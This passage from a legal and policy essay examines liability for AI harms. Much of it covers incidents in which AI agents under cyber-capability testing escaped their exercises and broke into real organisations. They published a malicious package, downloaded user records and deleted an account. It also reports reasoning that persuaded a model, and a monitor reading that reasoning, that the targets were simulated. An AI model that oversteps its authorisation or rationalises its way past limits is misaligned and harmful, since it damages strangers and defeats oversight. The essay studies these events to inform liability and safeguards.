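where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss if the user relies on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking. If following the link would have cost Moffatt C$5 worth of time, he should have done it whenever the chatbot was wrong more than about 0.8% of the time. Somebody who is merely curious about bereavement fares need not bother. A company that had to guarantee every answer would have to price the service for its most demanding user, or refuse whole subjects. The people who would lose most are those who cannot afford a lawyer or doctor and for whom a fallible answer is better than none.

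This argument is persuasive when a capable adult loses money after receiving the warning. It does not cover the Munich publishers, who had accepted no terms and whose reputation was at risk if other people believed the overview. It also does not cover Adam Raine, because the danger he faced was not a factual error he could have checked, and his illness made him less able to protect himself.

Even for a capable adult, much depends on how the warning is worded. If every answer carries a notice that AI can make mistakes, the user still cannot tell which answers are wrong, like the radiologist who knows that 2% of results are wrong but not which ones. If Air Canada's chatbot had replied that it could not find a rule on late applications and that Moffatt should read the linked policy before paying, he would have had little excuse for not reading it.

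## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

A chatbot does harm through what it tells people, but an AI agent can also run programs, open accounts and change data on other people's computers. It can therefore harm someone who has never used it. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that agents it was testing had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access.

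In July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and in September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had started looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (both 2026) cover similar incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

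### The exercise and the break-ins

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, where the player must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside firm built the test environments, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies it as Irregular. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access but did not specify which systems they could attack. The machines were connected to the internet, however, because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that it applies to released models, which is normal in tests of what a model can do.

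| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Decided to reach its fictional target through a public software library | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Could not find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
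| Internal research model | Lost its target when the test automatically shut it down | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It ran out of its computing allowance |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

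### Did the models only do what they were asked?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models "did what their evaluation asked", and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. There is a reasonable case for this view. A capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to attack something, the prompt set no limits, and its only statement about the surroundings was false. Good exercises look realistic, so a convincing company website does not prove that the company exists. On this view, the models resemble Citigroup's order-entry software, which carried out a bad instruction.

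Before starting, a professional human security tester agrees in writing which systems are in scope, which methods are off limits and whom to call if something goes wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls these terms the rules of engagement in its 2008 guide to security testing. Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. Iowa's state court administration hired two testers to try to break into a county courthouse. In 2019 police arrested them inside because county officials disputed the state's right to authorise the break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

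A competent tester who lost the target, or found a real company with a similar name, would have stopped and called the client. Anthropic had already accepted in July that a human participant would probably have realised what Mythos 5 was doing. To open an account it needed, the model spent hours looking for an email address and a phone number, and tried to find money to pay for one.

The comparison with human testers is unfair to the models in one respect, because the models had no written scope and nobody to call. The early version of Opus 4.6 also could not stop work and leave, as a human tester could have. It identified that its task had become impossible and tried eight times to end the session, but the command did not work because of another misconfiguration.

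By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and judged the conduct misaligned, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer did not want. It identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such information as real about 1% of the time. It once wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Since its reasoning had considered whether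 the systems were real, it is hard to argue that the instruction left it no choice.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the incident from a saved point, changed what the model saw, and measured how often the model then interacted with the company's systems.

| What Anthropic added | Continued to interact with the real company |
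|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site denying permission | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. The results suggest that Opus 4.7 would have respected a limit if anyone had set one, which supports Anthropic's July explanation. But a human tester does not need a separate notice for every system that is off limits, because the rule is to leave a system alone unless its owner has agreed.

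Anthropic's evidence is also limited, because it relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results and because a replay that begins halfway through an attack may make the model more likely to continue. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with access to its transcripts and staff. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also weakens the case for blaming the misconfiguration. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

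### Negligence by the tester, the developer or the user

Anthropic has notified the organisations affected by its own four incidents, but no court has decided who should pay for the damage. Negligence is the most natural claim, since the organisations had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular and a strict product liability claim would be difficult. Strict product liability normally applies to products a company has supplied to others, and Anthropic was running the models itself before release.

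Anthropic has already listed much of what a claimant would want to prove. It wrote that checking the internet connections beforehand, monitoring the logs as the tests ran, or reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to the company's security. Those changes do not prove that it was careless earlier, but its description of what went wrong could be used as evidence that it was.

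Some rough arithmetic shows why a court might find the missing checks careless. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them led to a break-in. If each break-in caused losses of $500,000, the average expected loss was

6 × $500,000 ÷ 141,006 ≈ $21 a run

Any precaution that would have prevented the break-ins for less than $21 a run was worth taking. Checking a test environment once covers every run in it, so the check would probably have cost far less than that per run. The loss figure is invented, but the conclusion would change only if the loss were very small.

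It would be harder to show that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 carelessly. Anthropic made two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting that a blocked task could not be done. The version without this practice scored slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the chosen version.

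Like the longer lockout that Tesla could have introduced, this gives the claimant an alternative that the developer could have built. But negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have done with the information available then, and Anthropic had weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy. The claimant would also have to prove that the other version would not have published the package. It is easier to prove that the network connection caused the incidents, since Anthropic itself believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

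Irregular could be negligent for building an environment with an open connection, depending on what the two companies had agreed. Their contract can divide the cost between them, but it cannot take away a third party's claim. The third party may still struggle to recover its loss, because most of it was probably the cost of investigating and repairing systems. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas storage facility recover purely financial losses in negligence. A company whose records a model had deleted would argue that its property was damaged, but courts disagree on whether data counts as property.

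In these tests Anthropic was both developer and user. Ordinarily the user would be a customer, who could be negligent for giving an agent more access than the job needed or for leaving it to run unattended after signs of trouble. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to break into real systems when nobody has told it to carry out a cyberattack. If so, a customer who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet has little reason to expect a break-in, and a victim would have a stronger claim against the developer.

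### Computer-misuse law and the need for intent

Computer-misuse laws are aimed at people who break in intentionally. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to "whoever intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, wording that Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) examines. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular seems to have intended a model to enter a real company's system. A victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can sue under the CFAA, but the Act expressly rules out lawsuits for negligently designed software. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires that a person know the access is unauthorised.

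If an employee had reasoned as Mythos 5 did and carried on, a prosecutor could have asked a jury to infer that the employee knew the target was real. The model's reasoning cannot supply the missing intent, because it is not a person's state of mind. Someone who deliberately sends an agent to attack a stranger cannot claim to lack intent, and neither can a programmer who designs a trading program to exploit other traders' mistakes.

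### Who "accesses" a website through an agent

In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, considered who is accessing a website when an AI agent visits it. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, but the assistant continued to visit without an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Harvard JOLT Digest, the judge distinguished between the user's consent and the platform's, and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

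Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the store, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and cancelled the order in Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) summarises Judge Milan Smith's opinion, which started from the word "whoever" in the CFAA. The opinion reasoned that the CFAA deals with access by a person, and that the assistant is a tool the customer uses to access Amazon's computers. Receiving pictures of the customer's screen and sending back instructions does not by itself mean that Perplexity has entered Amazon's servers.

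Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Congress wrote the CFAA to stop hacking. If Perplexity were liable, its customers might also be criminals for helping it gain unauthorised access while they shopped. The judges reached the same conclusion under California's computer-crime statute, although that law defines access more broadly.

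In this decision, the court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it sent the case back to the district judge. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out that the court did not create new rules for AI agents or address claims in tort. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, leaving the ruling in place.

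The reasoning that the customer, not the developer, "accesses" a system works well when a customer asks for a toaster and the agent buys one on Amazon, because the customer wanted to access Amazon. It works less well if the agent enters a system the customer has never heard of. The customer would then be accessing that system without intending to, and the developer would not be accessing it at all, so nobody would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

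The ruling also would not help Anthropic in the way it helped Perplexity. Perplexity could say that its customers were using its tool, whereas Anthropic was using its own. If the user is the one who gains access, then Anthropic gained access, and its defence would have to be that it did not intend to.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (Assembly Bill 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". A developer sued for negligence therefore cannot argue in its defence that the model chose to attack without being told to.

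The section removes a defence but does not create a claim, so an injured company must still prove negligence or some other wrong. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer could therefore argue that the firm that built the test was at fault for leaving the connection open. It could also argue that the security company contributed to its own loss, because its automated scanner exposed the company's login details when it installed the package.

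Suppose that the company lost $2 million and a jury put 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the firm that built the test and 20% on the company itself. The company would bear

0.20 × $2 million = $400,000

and could collect the other $1.6 million from either defendant, because California makes wrongdoers jointly responsible for financial losses. The one that paid could then seek a contribution from the other. No share goes to the model.

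A defendant could revive the barred argument by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. The statute allows a defendant to argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, but not that the model did it by itself, and the two arguments are close. A court can distinguish them by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as negligence law usually does. A break-in is a foreseeable result of telling a model to break into things and leaving it connected to the internet, even though Anthropic could hardly have predicted that Mythos 5 would publish that particular package. If an agent hacked a stranger while booking a holiday, its developer would have a much better argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

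### An agent that the law does not treat as a person

English law reaches a similar result without a special statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce confirmed that AI has no legal personality, so a defendant cannot pass the blame to it. The American Law Institute took the same view in its 2006 summary of agency law, which describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, meaning a person who can act for and bind someone else.

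In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for the most advanced robots. But a robot with legal personality cannot pay a claim unless somebody gives it money or insurance. Its owner might also use it to avoid liability, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

The taskforce expected developers to bear more of the liability as systems become more autonomous. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a brief can check every line before filing it, but someone who leaves an agent to work for 30 hours sees very little of what it does. More therefore depends on how the developer trained the agent and what limits it built in. But users still decide what an agent can access, and a user who gives it every company password also takes on a good deal of responsibility.

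### Three standards for developers

Legal scholars disagree about how much care a developer should have to take to avoid liability. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude that developers already face substantial liability under existing tort law if they fail to take reasonable care in building, storing, testing or releasing advanced systems, and that falling behind the industry's best safety practices increases their risk of liability. They also acknowledge great uncertainty about how courts will apply the law.

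Ordinary negligence law already exists and can adapt to new dangers. However, the claimant needs evidence that only the developer holds. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of its own failures, but a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to publish less.

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, considers a malpractice standard for AI developers. It would judge them by their profession's customary practice, as the Bolam test does for doctors. Choi thinks this standard suits work that society depends on, that carries serious risks and on which experts legitimately disagree, but he does not think AI development qualifies yet. For the near term he favours strict liability, because AI is still new and society can do without it. Later, courts could use the malpractice standard where experts still disagree about good practice and ordinary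 negligence where they agree.

A malpractice standard, which judges conduct against professional custom, would be risky in a young industry because everyone may be making the same mistake. Several developers' agents carried out similar break-ins within a few months, and each developer could cite the others' practices as evidence of custom. Under Bolitho, a court could still reject a custom that had no logical basis.

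Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. Strict liability seems fair when the injured party is a stranger who gained nothing from the test and could not have inspected it. It also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

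Existing law on dangerous activities does not fit the test incidents well. American courts usually impose strict liability under it only when an activity carries a serious risk of physical harm even if everyone takes reasonable care. These incidents damaged data, and isolating the tests would have prevented them. Strict liability could also have the harmful effect of discouraging developers from testing dangerous abilities before release, although a developer that skipped the tests would face the same liability after release, when the harm could be far greater.

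The table shows how each standard would probably apply to a developer in Anthropic's position, assuming the claimant can prove causation and a loss the law recognises.

| What went wrong | Ordinary negligence | Malpractice standard | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked that the test was offline | Liable | Liable, since few experts would defend it | Liable |
| The model could not end an impossible task | Probably liable | Probably liable | Liable |
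| The developer chose the more usable version | Uncertain | Probably not liable | Liable |
| The model broke out despite every reasonable precaution | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

The choice of liability standard matters less for these incidents than the debate suggests, because ordinary negligence already covers the most obvious failures. It would matter much more if a developer had isolated its tests properly and its model still found a way out that nobody knew about. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so its case may be closer to the last row of the table.

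US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. Neither bill is aimed at developers that harm strangers while testing their own models. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

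### Permissions, confirmation and isolation

A developer should start by telling the agent which systems it may touch, which Anthropic's prompts did not do. But written limits can lose their effect as the agent continues. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay within scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The network should therefore enforce the limit by letting the agent connect only to listed machines, so that it cannot reach a stranger's machine, whatever it concludes about the real world.

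A fully isolated test may reveal less about how a model behaves when it has internet access. The UK AI Security Institute normally left internet access on in its cyber tests but no longer does. A compromise is to route all traffic through a gateway that allows only approved addresses and halts the run if the agent tries any other. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

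Some actions need a person's approval because nobody can easily undo them, such as publishing software, deleting an account or spending money. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each one, the job would take

1,881 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 16 hours

and the reviewer would probably end up clicking through, like the Citigroup trader with 711 warnings. Approving only 20 irreversible actions would take ten minutes. The software should decide which actions need approval by their type, since an agent that has talked itself into believing that nothing is real will not think it needs to ask.

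The same problem affects automated monitoring. When one of Anthropic's AI monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic let it see only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

The agent also needs a way to stop. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a command for abandoning an impossible task and a promise of no penalty for using it. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had such a command, and testing whether it worked would have taken minutes.
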